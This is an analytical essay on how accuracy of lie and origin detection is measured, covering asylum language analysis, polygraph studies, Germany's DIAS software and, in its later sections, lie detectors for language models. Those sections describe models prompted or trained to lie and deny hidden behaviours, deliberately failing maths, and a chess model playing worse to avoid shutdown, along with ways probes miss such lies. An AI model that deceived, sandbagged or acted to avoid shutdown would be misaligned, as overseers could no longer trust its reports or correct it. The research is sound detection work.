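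These scores are less impressive than they look, because five of the seven voices were Ghanaian. A listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71%, higher than the undergraduates or the professionals. Every group had a higher error rate on the Nigerian voices than on the Ghanaian ones, and the gap was largest among the LADO professionals. Balanced accuracy is therefore lower than the raw score for every group, because the Nigerian voices count for half of it but only two sevenths of the raw score. For the LADO professionals, it is below 0.55 even when "unsure" answers are excluded. Their typical mistake was to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian, which in asylum terms is a false negative rather than the wrongful rejection that refugee lawyers complain about.

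More confident listeners were not right more often. The Ghanaians chose the most confident answers far more often than any other group, while the undergraduates and phoneticians were the most likely to say "unsure". The test used only seven voices, but the result casts some doubt on reports that grade a claim from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". To support such a scale, someone would need to show that cases in the top grade turn out right more often than those in the grade below.

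The professionals' 50% result may not apply to casework. They heard short, fixed clips instead of a full interview, and they could not follow their usual method, which for some includes consulting a native speaker. None had expertise in the varieties of English involved, and some may not have known enough phonetics to use the reference sheet. At least one commented on the intonation of each voice rather than its vowels and consonants.

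These points are fair, but they do not fully excuse the results. Matras found that the linguist who signed a British report usually did not know the language either, so the experiment gives some evidence of what such a linguist could contribute alone. The phoneticians also had no expertise in Ghanaian English, yet they did much better with the same three pages.

The small number of voices is a bigger weakness. One voice misled 44% of the Ghanaians but only 10% of the academics, while another misled 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics. Because results vary so much from voice to voice, two Nigerian speakers are too few to establish how well any group detects Nigerians, however many people listen to them.

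Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, cite only one comparison of linguists and non-linguists on the same task besides this experiment. In that study (Hedegard, 2015), native speakers did at least as well as linguists who specialised in the language. Neither study reproduced real casework. The language-analysis firms may know more than they publish. Sprakab said on its website that it tested its analysts blind "continuously", with independent outside checks, but a description of testing doesn't show how well the analysts performed.

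Forensic phonetics, the wider field that includes LADO, has had some famous successes in cases where the answer later became known. In the 1970s the dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed the voice on a hoax tape about the Yorkshire Ripper murders in the northern suburbs of Sunderland. Police arrested the hoaxer in 2005, and he lived within two miles of the area Ellis had named. French's laboratory later analysed the speech of a man who called himself the Earl of Buckingham and refused to say who he was. The laboratory concluded that he was probably from the United States, and a few days later his sister in Florida recognised his photograph. But the laboratory had handled between 5 and 20 such profiles a year since the late 1980s, and a few cases with known answers do not provide an error rate for the rest.

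### The Dutch amnesty of 2007

In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted an amnesty to a group of asylum seekers whom the state had earlier refused. Some of them could then give the immigration service, the IND, their real identity without losing their status, even if it contradicted their original claim. This allowed the IND to compare its old language analyses with the origins now established, which it did for 124 cases.

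In 2010, Tina Cambier-Langeveld, who worked for the IND, published a closer study of eight of these cases. In each one, an outside expert had also written a counter-report. The table follows Wilson's summary of the cases.

| Claimed origin | Established origin | IND analysis | Counter-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Not South Sudan; Nigeria | Plausible that the person grew up in Sudan |
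| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone; features of Nigerian Pidgin |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh area) | Armenia | Armenia | Not possible to determine |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Not Sierra Leone; Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Not Sierra Leone; possibly Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
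| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Definitely not Saudi Arabia; definitely Iraq | Possible that the person is from Saudi Arabia |
| Azerbaijan (near Karabakh) | Armenia | Definitely Armenia; not Azerbaijan | Hardly any doubt about Karabakh or nearby |

The IND rejected all eight claims, all of which were false. Of the counter-reports, one agreed with the IND, two reached no conclusion and five supported the false claim with varying degrees of certainty. Wilson counts seven of the eight as incorrect, including the two that found origin "impossible to determine", which is harsh because an honest analyst should sometimes give that answer. The only counter-expert who was right was also the only native speaker, which added to the dispute over who should do this work.

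The IND was less accurate about where people actually came from. It named the right country in six cases, offered no alternative in one, and was wrong about the Jordanian, whom it traced "definitely" to Iraq. That report correctly rejected his claim to be Saudi, but its mistake would have been serious if officials had used it to decide where to deport him.

Eight out of eight is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the IND's true sensitivity was 63%, so that it missed more than a third of false claims. The chance of catching eight in a row would then be

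0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%, the conventional limit for the lower end of a 95% interval. So even if these were eight randomly chosen false claims, the result would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 63% to 100%. It contains no information about specificity. There were no true claims among the eight, so the formula for specificity gives zero divided by zero. An analyst who rejected every applicant without listening to the tape would have had the same perfect score.

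Maaike Verrips, of the rival Dutch firm De Taalstudio, made this objection in 2011, writing that the dataset contained "only false claimants who were correctly identified". Wilson replies that the full set of 124 did include true claims, that the skew among the eight was unintentional, and that these were real cases in which any competent analyst should have done well. This reasonably defends the comparison with the counter-experts, who did badly on cases they had agreed to judge, but it doesn't defend the IND's own score. Applicants normally commission a counter-report only after the official analysis has gone against them, so once all eight claims turned out to be false, eight correct rejections were more or less guaranteed. The 63% is therefore too high as a lower limit.

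Selection may also have skewed the counter-experts' results. A lawyer has no reason to submit a counter-report that damages the client, so reports that agreed with the IND may never have been submitted. Cambier-Langeveld also pointed out that counter-experts see only refused applicants and that their clients hire them to raise doubts. Some reports showed open sympathy, with phrases such as "I regret to say".

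The larger set would be a better guide, but Wilson's thesis gives no overall score for the 124. It does describe the 122 recordings that the IND handed over for research. Nine of these speakers had told the truth about their origin and 113 had not, so rejecting everyone would be right 93% of the time. Even if the IND had correctly accepted all nine true claims, the 95% interval for its specificity would start at about 66%, which is consistent with wrongly rejecting one honest applicant in three.

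The recordings are also a poor match for today's caseload. The IND began using language analysis in 1999, and the latest of these tapes dates from 2002, before the agency gave its interviewers a manual. The recordings are on cassettes of uneven quality and last from 6 to 53 minutes. Wilson's thesis lists 49 speakers who claimed to come from South Sudan, 38 from Sierra Leone and only one from Syria. Good results on Nigerians who said they were South Sudanese would not show that an agency can tell Syrian Kurds from Iraqi Kurds.

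The ground truth is also in some doubt. Cambier-Langeveld called the outcomes "clear beyond reasonable doubt", but Wilson could not establish whether anyone had investigated the new identities. People who had just received an amnesty had little reason to keep lying, unless they distrusted the government or feared what would happen if it ever sent them home.

### Selective verification

The Dutch cases are few, and they also tended to leave out both kinds of mistake that the IND's analysts could make. A liar whom the analysts had believed would probably have received asylum years earlier, and so would not have needed the amnesty or had any reason to disclose a different origin. A truthful applicant whom they had wrongly rejected had no other identity to disclose, so the error would be hard to recognise.

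The same problem is clearer in field studies of the polygraph, the lie detector that records pulse, breathing and sweating. These studies usually rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. But examiners get most confessions from people who have just failed the test, because those are the people they interrogate. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the test's measured accuracy.

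Suppose 400 crimes have two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent. The police give the suspects a polygraph test in random order, stop as soon as one fails, and interrogate that person. Assume the polygraph is worthless, so everyone has a 50% chance of failing. Of the guilty people they interrogate, 40% confess, and innocent people never do. A confession settles the case, and it also clears the other suspect if that person had already passed the test.

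| | All tests | Tests in cases settled by a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed | 150 | 60 |
| Guilty, passed | 150 | 0 |
| Innocent, failed | 150 | 0 |
| Innocent, passed | 150 | 20 |

The true sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. A researcher who collects the settled cases finds 80 tests, all of them correct, and reports that the test is perfectly accurate. Every guilty suspect who passed was let go, and every innocent suspect who failed kept denying the crime, so the study includes neither group. Having a second examiner score the same charts blind would not fix this bias, because the sample would still contain only charts that the first examiner read correctly.

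Real studies are less extreme, since other evidence settles some cases and some innocent people do confess. The direction of the bias depends on how the truth comes out. Confessions reveal the polygraph's successes, whereas British asylum appeals mostly reveal the language analysts' failures. Official language analysis would look nearly always right to someone who knew only the eight Dutch cases, and nearly always wrong to someone who knew only the appeals that Matras describes. Neither set represents ordinary cases, and adding more cases of the same kind would not correct the bias.

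An experimenter can avoid selective verification by deciding who lies. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl did this when it developed an automated interview for travellers, in which an animated border guard asks questions and software scores small facial movements. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea et al., 2018) describes an early test. About 30 volunteers took part in a role-play about packing a suitcase, some answering truthfully and others lying, and the software classified roughly three quarters of the test material correctly.

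The experimenters know who lied because they assigned the lies. But volunteers who lie on request have nothing to fear from being caught, while an honest traveller at a real border may be tired and frightened. If the software responds to signs of stress, the test could understate its accuracy because the lies are acted, or overstate it because the truth-tellers are calm. With 30 people, the margin of error is also about 15 percentage points either way.

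### What the 85% for DIAS refers to

Germany's asylum office (BAMF) has described the accuracy of its dialect software, DIAS, in several ways. In December 2018 the federal government told parliament that the average success rate was about 85%, and over 90% for Levantine Arabic. *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundestag 2018), which contains that answer, describes Levantine as the model's best-developed dialect and the most important in practice. In June 2024 Tobias Bocklet, of the technical university in Nuremberg, said at a BAMF event that DIAS assigned 86% of dialects correctly, against almost 77% for human experts. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja 2025) reports these figures and adds that BAMF, when asked about errors, replied that it had no error rate in the sense of the question. By June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, BAMF was describing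 the recognition rate as "up to 85%".

An average of 85% and a maximum of 85% are different claims. If 85% is the best DIAS achieves on any dialect, then either DIAS has become worse at recognising Levantine since 2018 or the two figures come from different kinds of test.

The 2018 answer at least describes how BAMF arrived at 85%. BAMF built the model from more than 8,000 Arabic recordings and tested it on several hundred others that language experts had validated. Experts also checked some reports from real cases, and the government said these spot checks confirmed the result. Holding test recordings back from the model is the right procedure, and 85% is far better than the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common dialects. Opposition politicians first asked about the software in *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Sitte,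 Domscheit-Berg and colleagues, 2017), which cited a 2016 paper whose method had reached only 60% on Arabic dialects. That paper used broadcast speech, so its result is not directly comparable.

The figure is the share of recordings that the software put in the same broad dialect group as the experts did. It does not measure how often the software identified the country of origin correctly, and it does not count asylum decisions. The ground truth is therefore another expert judgement, and Bocklet's comparison raises a question about how accurate such judgements are. Suppose only 77% of the labels in the test set were right. Software that was always right would then agree with 77% of the labels, and 85% agreement would mean that the software had learned to repeat some of the experts' mistakes. This may be unfair to the experts who labelled the test set, because they may have had more time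 or known where the speakers came from. But if experts scored 77% in Nuremberg, they must have been marked against an answer key more reliable than their own opinion, and it is important to know what that key was.

An average across dialects also cannot be converted into sensitivity and specificity. For people who say they are Syrian, the figure for Levantine Arabic gives an idea of specificity. If the software recognises over 90% of Levantine speakers, it puts fewer than 10% of them in another group, which an officer might take as contradicting their claim. Sensitivity depends on how often the software mistakes Egyptian, Iraqi or Gulf speakers for Levantine ones, and the government gave no figure for that. A five-by-five table showing how many recordings of each dialect went into each group would give both measures for every pair of dialects.

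The table would also show how many recordings there were of each dialect. If "several hundred" meant 300, evenly divided, each dialect would have 60, and a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. It is also unclear whether the test speakers resembled applicants. If the experts validated a recording only when its dialect was obvious, they left out the hard cases, such as people from border regions.

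Figures from real cases in the Bundestag answer suggest that this matters. Between September 2017 and November 2018, officers recorded whether the DIAS report supported the applicant in 2,333 cases, and in 427 of them (18%) it did not. The report did not support the applicant in 2 of 354 cases in Heidelberg, compared with 61 of 112 in Eisenhüttenstadt. Most of those tested in Heidelberg said they came from Syria, Iraq, Algeria, Tunisia or Morocco. In Eisenhüttenstadt, half said they came from Sudan or Chad, and BAMF's current list of dialects has no group for either country.

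Many of the people in Eisenhüttenstadt may have been lying, or the software may have had no suitable group for Sudanese or Chadian Arabic and assigned honest speakers to another group. The officers' entries cannot show which explanation is right, but testing the software on a few dozen recordings of people with Sudanese papers could. If all 2,333 applicants across the country had told the truth and each had a 15% chance of being put in the wrong group, about 350 would have been assigned the wrong dialect.

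The software's performance on the languages of Afghanistan is even less well documented, because the published test covered only Arabic. BAMF later added Dari, Persian and Pashto, then stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023, according to Verfassungsblog. BAMF may have dropped Pashto because it was monitoring the results. Without figures for each language, outsiders cannot tell whether DIAS does any better on Dari and Persian. Nicolas Chevreux, a legal adviser whose clients are mostly Afghans, told Mrkaja that some reports had even listed Vietnamese. This is possible, since the commercial product behind DIAS came with a model of more than 25 languages and dialects.

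Germany has been promising an outside evaluation of DIAS almost from the start. In a freedom-of-information request, *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, Ozkul (2022) cites an official answer saying that results were expected in the second quarter of 2018. In December 2018 the government said that no scientific monitoring was taking place but that it was planning some. The Nuremberg researchers began their work at the end of 2023 and carried out the evaluation in 2024. In June 2026 their report was still unpublished, with no date set. A percentage was announced at a BAMF event, but that does not meet the standard set by Liberman, whose consortium supplied training data for DIAS. He told Mrkaja that he would want a well-documented quantitative evaluation before believing that the software can sort people into clearly defined dialects.

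### A blind test

Wilson tried to organise a proper comparison of the human analysts. In 2010 five organisations said they were willing in principle: Verified, Sprakab, De Taalstudio, the IND and the Swiss government's unit, LINGUA. When Wilson sent them the details in April 2012, one never replied, another said the project did not fit its research interests, and only one agreed to take part as proposed. Wilson dropped the study because there was no other organisation to compare it with.

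The plan was to send the agencies recordings from the Dutch amnesty with the claimed origins, ask each agency for its normal report, and promise them anonymity. The agencies would listen on a website that logged how long they spent or from discs they could load into their own software. Wilson set aside the eight recordings that Cambier-Langeveld had discussed in print and would not have given Verified the five it had already checked for the IND. The IND could not take part in any test of accuracy because its staff might remember the cases.

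Wilson expected to learn more from the content of the reports than from the scores, for instance whether two agencies that noticed the same features drew opposite conclusions. That was sensible because Cambier-Langeveld had already reported that most of the recorded speakers' claims were false, so the participants would probably have known which answer to expect.

An expectation of that kind can change what people hear. In an experiment by Helen Fraser and colleagues in 2011, 190 people listened to a poor recording from a criminal case. Hardly anyone heard a confession in it at first. One group then read a transcript containing the alleged confession and a story in which the caller was guilty. Afterwards, 30% of that group were confident they could hear the confession. Half of those still heard it after seeing evidence against it. Training in phonetics had no clear effect on the listeners'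 final verdict.

A better test would need new recordings. Plenty of asylum seekers have good documents, and researchers could pay them to take part once their cases are closed. The sample should include people who moved abroad as teenagers, people from border towns and people whose parents spoke another dialect at home. For the false claims, researchers could recruit speakers from neighbouring countries and offer them a bonus if they pass as Syrian. These lies would be acted, as in the iBorderCtrl test, but that matters less here because the analyst is listening for dialect, not signs of nervousness. The volunteers would still have practised less than someone whose future depends on passing.

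The analysts should not know how many claims are true, and preferably should not know that they are taking a test. In Britain this would be fairly easy to arrange with the supplier's consent, because analysts already receive a reference number instead of a name. The Home Office could book volunteers into ordinary interview slots, and an outside body could keep the list of true origins until all the reports were in. Each volunteer could also describe a picture over the telephone, so that DIAS and the human analysts would be tested on the same people.

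Before the test begins, the organisers would have to write down which grades count as a finding against the speaker. They should report inconclusive results separately, and give sensitivity and specificity for each pair of dialects instead of one average. They would also need many more voices than Wilson's seven. If the true specificity is about 95%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes roughly 200 truthful speakers for a single claimed origin, and a sensible test would include a similar number of false claims. At the £350 Britain paid for each language analysis in 2012, 400 analyses would cost £140,000 before paying the volunteers, compared with the almost one million euros a year Germany spends on DIAS.

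## Building test cases in which an AI model is known to be lying

Researchers who test a lie detector on a language model can decide when the model lies, as the iBorderCtrl team did with its volunteers. But they also have to show that the model knows the truth, because a model that gives a false answer may simply be wrong, whereas a volunteer who packed a suitcase knows what is in it. The two main methods are to check that a model knows a fact and then prompt it to say something else, and to train a model to hold a hidden belief and deny it. Researchers call a model trained in this way a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. Most detectors do much better on prompted lies than on trained ones.

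### Telling a model to lie

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced the Apollo probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it on statements such as "The blue whale is the", which break off before they become true or false, so the probe could learn to tell an instruction to be honest from one to deceive, but not to recognise false facts. They tested the probe on more elaborate scenarios, such as role-play and a model concealing insider trading, and reported that it caught at least 96% of the lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

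When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. According to the paper, the cut-off came from averaging the probe's scores over each harmless answer and finding the value that 1% of those averages exceeded. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and found the value that 1% of those scores exceeded.

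A cut-off set to flag 1% of pooled tokens can flag a larger share of answers. Suppose 97 harmless answers are 300 tokens long, with token scores scattered between 0 and 1, and three more are only 10 tokens long and score about 5. The short answers supply just 30 of the 29,130 tokens, so the pooled cut-off is slightly below 1. The probe then flags all three short answers, a false positive rate of 3% rather than 1%.

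With the cut-off set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-play test instead of 96%. The probe and its scores were the same, so the corrected cut-off must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless answers. The mistake does not affect the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change the share of lies caught.

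Cooney and colleagues also built a larger set of prompted lies, called Varied Deception. They took trivia questions, used another model to remove those with wrong or ambiguous answers, and kept only the ones that the model under test answered correctly when it wasn't asked to lie. The model then answered each question twice, once with one of 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and once with one of 64 that encouraged lying. The instructions that encouraged lying included direct orders, role-play and pressure, and half of them told the model to stick to its story if challenged.

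Four detectors were tested on 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because earlier results on a more capable model had been poor, and some researchers suspected that capability was the reason.

A simpler explanation for part of the judge model's improvement is that some models write out reasoning that the judge can read. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning, and 0.85 on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which can, although the two models have the same score on the study's capability index. Without reasoning to read, the judge had only a false answer to assess, which may be an honest mistake.

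### Lies under pressure

A direct order is an unusual reason for lying, so Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to cover a wider range of motives and subjects. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. In the benchmark, a model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, and a lie is an answer that contradicts that belief.

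Five of the datasets rely on prompts. In one, the model receives an instruction to deceive. In another, it has to convince the user of something about itself that it believes to be false, such as that it is human. A third concerns insider trading. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes two more, in which the pressure to lie comes from a harmful request, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. The model either picks a multiple-choice answer that contradicts its earlier one or denies knowing something it has shown it knows. The last two datasets come from model organisms. One denies knowing the user's gender, and the other answers falsely when a trigger appears.

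Detectors that worked on one dataset often failed on another. Apollo-type probes, with a cut-off that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests, had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. A judge model that read the transcripts did best overall, but it couldn't detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

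On those denials, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A high score on this dataset would not be convincing either, because a rule that flags every "I don't know" reaches an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama without looking inside the model. Denials of knowledge made up 125 of Llama's 139 lies and 135 of its 2,000 honest answers.

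Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only answers with identical wording. They built a detector from the difference between Llama's activations on questions it can answer and on questions nobody can answer, and it scored 0.79 on these answers. About one in 40 randomly chosen directions in the activations scored above 0.73, so the detector's advantage over random directions is real but small. The method worked better on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, although the Gemma test included only 34 lies.

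The labels in this benchmark are also less certain than its size suggests. Cooney and colleagues asked a model without the usual safety refusals to check the answer key for Llama's multiple-choice answers under harmful pressure. It disputed the key for 13% of the answers labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disputed label were the wrong way round, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only

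(0.66 + 0.87) / 2 ≈ 0.77

The real ceiling is probably higher, because a model can believe a wrong answer in the key, and it would still be lying if it contradicted that answer under pressure.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with labels in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families by asking each question neutrally and then again under pressure. In one of their 12 settings, a model playing chess learns that its developers will shut it down and delete it if its rating goes above 1,200, and it then chooses a worse move.

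At first, Hopkins and colleagues inferred lies from signals such as a change of answer. But models also change their answers at random, so many random changes were labeled as lies told to please the user. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with the full background information, about 25% of the labels changed. As with DIAS, the labels therefore depend partly on another judge's opinion. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of the examples, depending on the category, but the annotator checked only five or ten examples in each.

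### Different detectors for different lies

Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but on new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without this training. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task also worked on the chess games, where the model pretends to be less able than it is, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Detectors seemed to transfer where the transcripts looked alike, regardless of why the model lied.

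Moustafa and colleagues trained the same simple probe separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, then tested each version on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. No single type of lie was the best training data for all four. When the probe read an early layer of the model, training on exaggerations worked best for a model convincing the user of something about itself, fabrications for the harmful multiple-choice questions, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. For the gender secret, the probe did best with none of these extra examples. A mixture of all three types was never best. They ran no significance tests, so some of this ordering may be noise.

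The failure on denials of knowledge is too large to be noise. Nearly all of the probes had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19 on that dataset, while a probe trained on half of it scored about 0.95 on the other half. So the model's activations contain the information needed to detect these lies, but a probe trained on other lies tends to rate them as more honest than truthful answers. Reversing the probe's scores would help only someone who already knew what kind of lie to expect.

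Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) make roughly this argument for specialised probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They replaced the Apollo probe's general instruction to be deceptive with instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
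|---|---|
| Original Apollo instructions | 0.689 |
| One new probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is less useful than it looks, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner after seeing all the probes' scores on that dataset, whereas someone monitoring a real model would have to choose in advance. The researchers therefore also generated scenarios for each kind of deception and checked whether the matching probe did well. The matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Knowing the kind of lie in advance helps, but less than the table suggests. Even this test favoured the probes, because its scenarios also instructed the model to deceive.

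Specialisation made the largest difference on a set of known facts from the MASK benchmark, where instructions about lying under pressure raised the probe's AUROC from 0.374 (worse than chance) to 0.697 (mediocre).

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of a lie. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit probes that mainly detect whether the model received a certain kind of instruction, which would be absent when a model lies without being told to.

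### Training a model to keep a secret

Safety researchers worry most about a model that acquires a hidden aim during training and lies to protect it. Model organisms imitate this by being trained to lie rather than prompted to, but the training makes it harder to tell what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to respond by reflex, without any belief about the answer, as Smith and colleagues suspected of the model that gave Alice wrong answers.

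Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The developers of one group of models, which were trained to do badly on tests, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

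Many of these model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes makes false claims about itself even before anyone trains it to lie. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary model about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it falsely confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

They therefore built 13 organisms of their own from those two Qwen models, which have 27 billion parameters each and write out their reasoning. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours. Some believe the user is female, and others believe the user is male. The rest make deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English, invent academic references on AI safety, avoid helping with anything that might hurt animals, promote themselves over rival models, or give only praise to people who seem to work for the AI company Anthropic. All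 of them deny the behaviour when asked directly.

To make an organism, the researchers first wrote instructions describing the behaviour and how to deny it. The model answered about 2,000 questions with these instructions in place, and a second model lightly edited the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers. In one example, the trained model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

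To check that the organisms held these beliefs, the researchers relied mainly on their written reasoning and discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the training data had included such reasoning, so a model may have learned to write it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of the belief in tasks outside the training data. They asked one organism to translate into French a sentence in which the speaker went to the bakery and was pleased with the trip. In French, the speaker's gender determines whether "went" is *allé* or *allée* and whether "pleased" is *content* or *contente*. The organism chose the feminine form both times. Because the masculine is the default in French, this is better evidence of a belief than masculine forms would have been from an organism trained to think the user is a man.

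On a range of such tasks, the gender organisms acted on their assigned belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The male version from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time, and the female version in the original set of gender organisms assumed a man 23% of the time. A score of 100% isn't necessary, because many tasks allow an answer that doesn't depend on gender. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles in which the maths was hidden in words.

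But these tests covered only the gender and maths organisms, which make up 6 of the 13. For the other seven, the evidence of what the model believes is written reasoning that the researchers trained it to produce.

### From prompted to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then asked the organisms directly about their secrets. They also asked control questions of the same form about things the organisms had no reason to hide, such as whether a gender organism knew the user's age or hair colour. These controls meant that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising questions about the user. All the detectors except the judge did far worse than on the trivia lies in Varied Deception.

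| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. Did-You-Lie has the same median AUROC on trained lies as the Apollo probe, but it seems the best of the three because its cut-off, which the researchers had set on ordinary requests in the same way, still separated some of the lies from the honest answers. The judge's balanced accuracy also fell, from 0.97 and 0.95 on trivia lies from the two original Qwen models to 0.82 on the organisms.

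Training may not be what hides the lies from detectors, because the kind of lie also changed. A trivia lie contradicts a fact about the world, while a gender organism conceals what it assumes about the user. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model with the gender instructions instead of training it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so they failed on this kind of lie whether it was prompted or trained. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that its later drop came from the training. The test covered only one kind of secret in one model.

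The organisms may also differ from a model that began lying without anyone intending it. They were trained on answers that the original model gave under instructions, so their lies probably still resemble prompted ones. Unintended lying could arise at any stage of training.

### Why verified lies may be easier to catch

Verifying what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can only include lies that leave some trace. Cooney and colleagues admit that this circularity favours their judge, because they verified the model organisms' lies by looking for the belief in the written reasoning, which the judge also reads.

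Testing only on lies that researchers can verify from a model's written reasoning can greatly overstate a judge's sensitivity. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the truth in 60 of them. A judge catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, while a probe catches half of each group. The judge's true sensitivity is 54% and the probe's is 50%. If the test set contains only the 60 verifiable lies, the judge scores 90% and the probe still scores 50%. The polygraph studies have the same bias because they relied on confessions to verify lies.

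The filter may also make the probes look more accurate than they are, because a model that spells out its plan to deny something may have clearer signs of the lie in its activations than one that doesn't. Cooney and colleagues raise the open question of whether lies that one method can detect are also easier for other methods to detect.

Evidence of what a model believes can come from its actions, its activations or an argument that its training must have produced the belief, but any one of these may not be enough alone. Some methods of eliciting a belief can also change it. For example, starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does little harm, but starting it with part of the answer may create the belief.

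Test sets based on general knowledge instead favour judges that check facts. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a competition for lie detectors that used datasets from nine independent teams and the same definition of lying as Liars' Bench. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the public leaderboard with a judge that saw only the conversation. Adding information from inside the suspect model raised this only to 0.945. The judge first answered the user's question, then checked the suspect's claims. This method detects lies to the extent that the two models know the same things.

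EleutherAI tested this explanation with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 had answered half of them correctly in all five attempts and the other half wrongly in all five. The researchers paired every question with the same apology for not knowing the answer, so the apology was a lie for the half that Gemma had answered correctly. Three judges still distinguished the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether one small judge model could answer the question worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. So the judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. They have no comparable way to guess whether a model has a hidden aim, and they performed at chance when the suspect's denials were about itself and there was no outside fact to check.

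Researchers can also use models that already give false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor political topics. The models often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the information. On 90 such questions, asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them.

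The falsehoods in this test arose outside any experiment, which is an advantage. The labels are still a compromise, because they record whether an answer is factually wrong rather than whether the model believes it. An occasional correct answer shows that the model can produce the truth, but not that it disbelieves the official version whenever it repeats it. An uncensored judge also succeeds at this task, which suggests that much of it is again fact-checking.

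### A weak hope and a strong hope

How serious these problems are depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a lie detector will be one useful signal among several in an audit, which it may be even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control.

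The weak hope is much easier to test. Researchers can build a model that does something harmful and see whether auditors find the harm more often with the detector than without it. This avoids most of the circularity because researchers don't have to prove what the model believes. There is also a good argument for aiming no higher, since audits are meant to prevent harm whatever the model believes. A model may even have a harmful goal without knowing it. It could then deny the goal honestly, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

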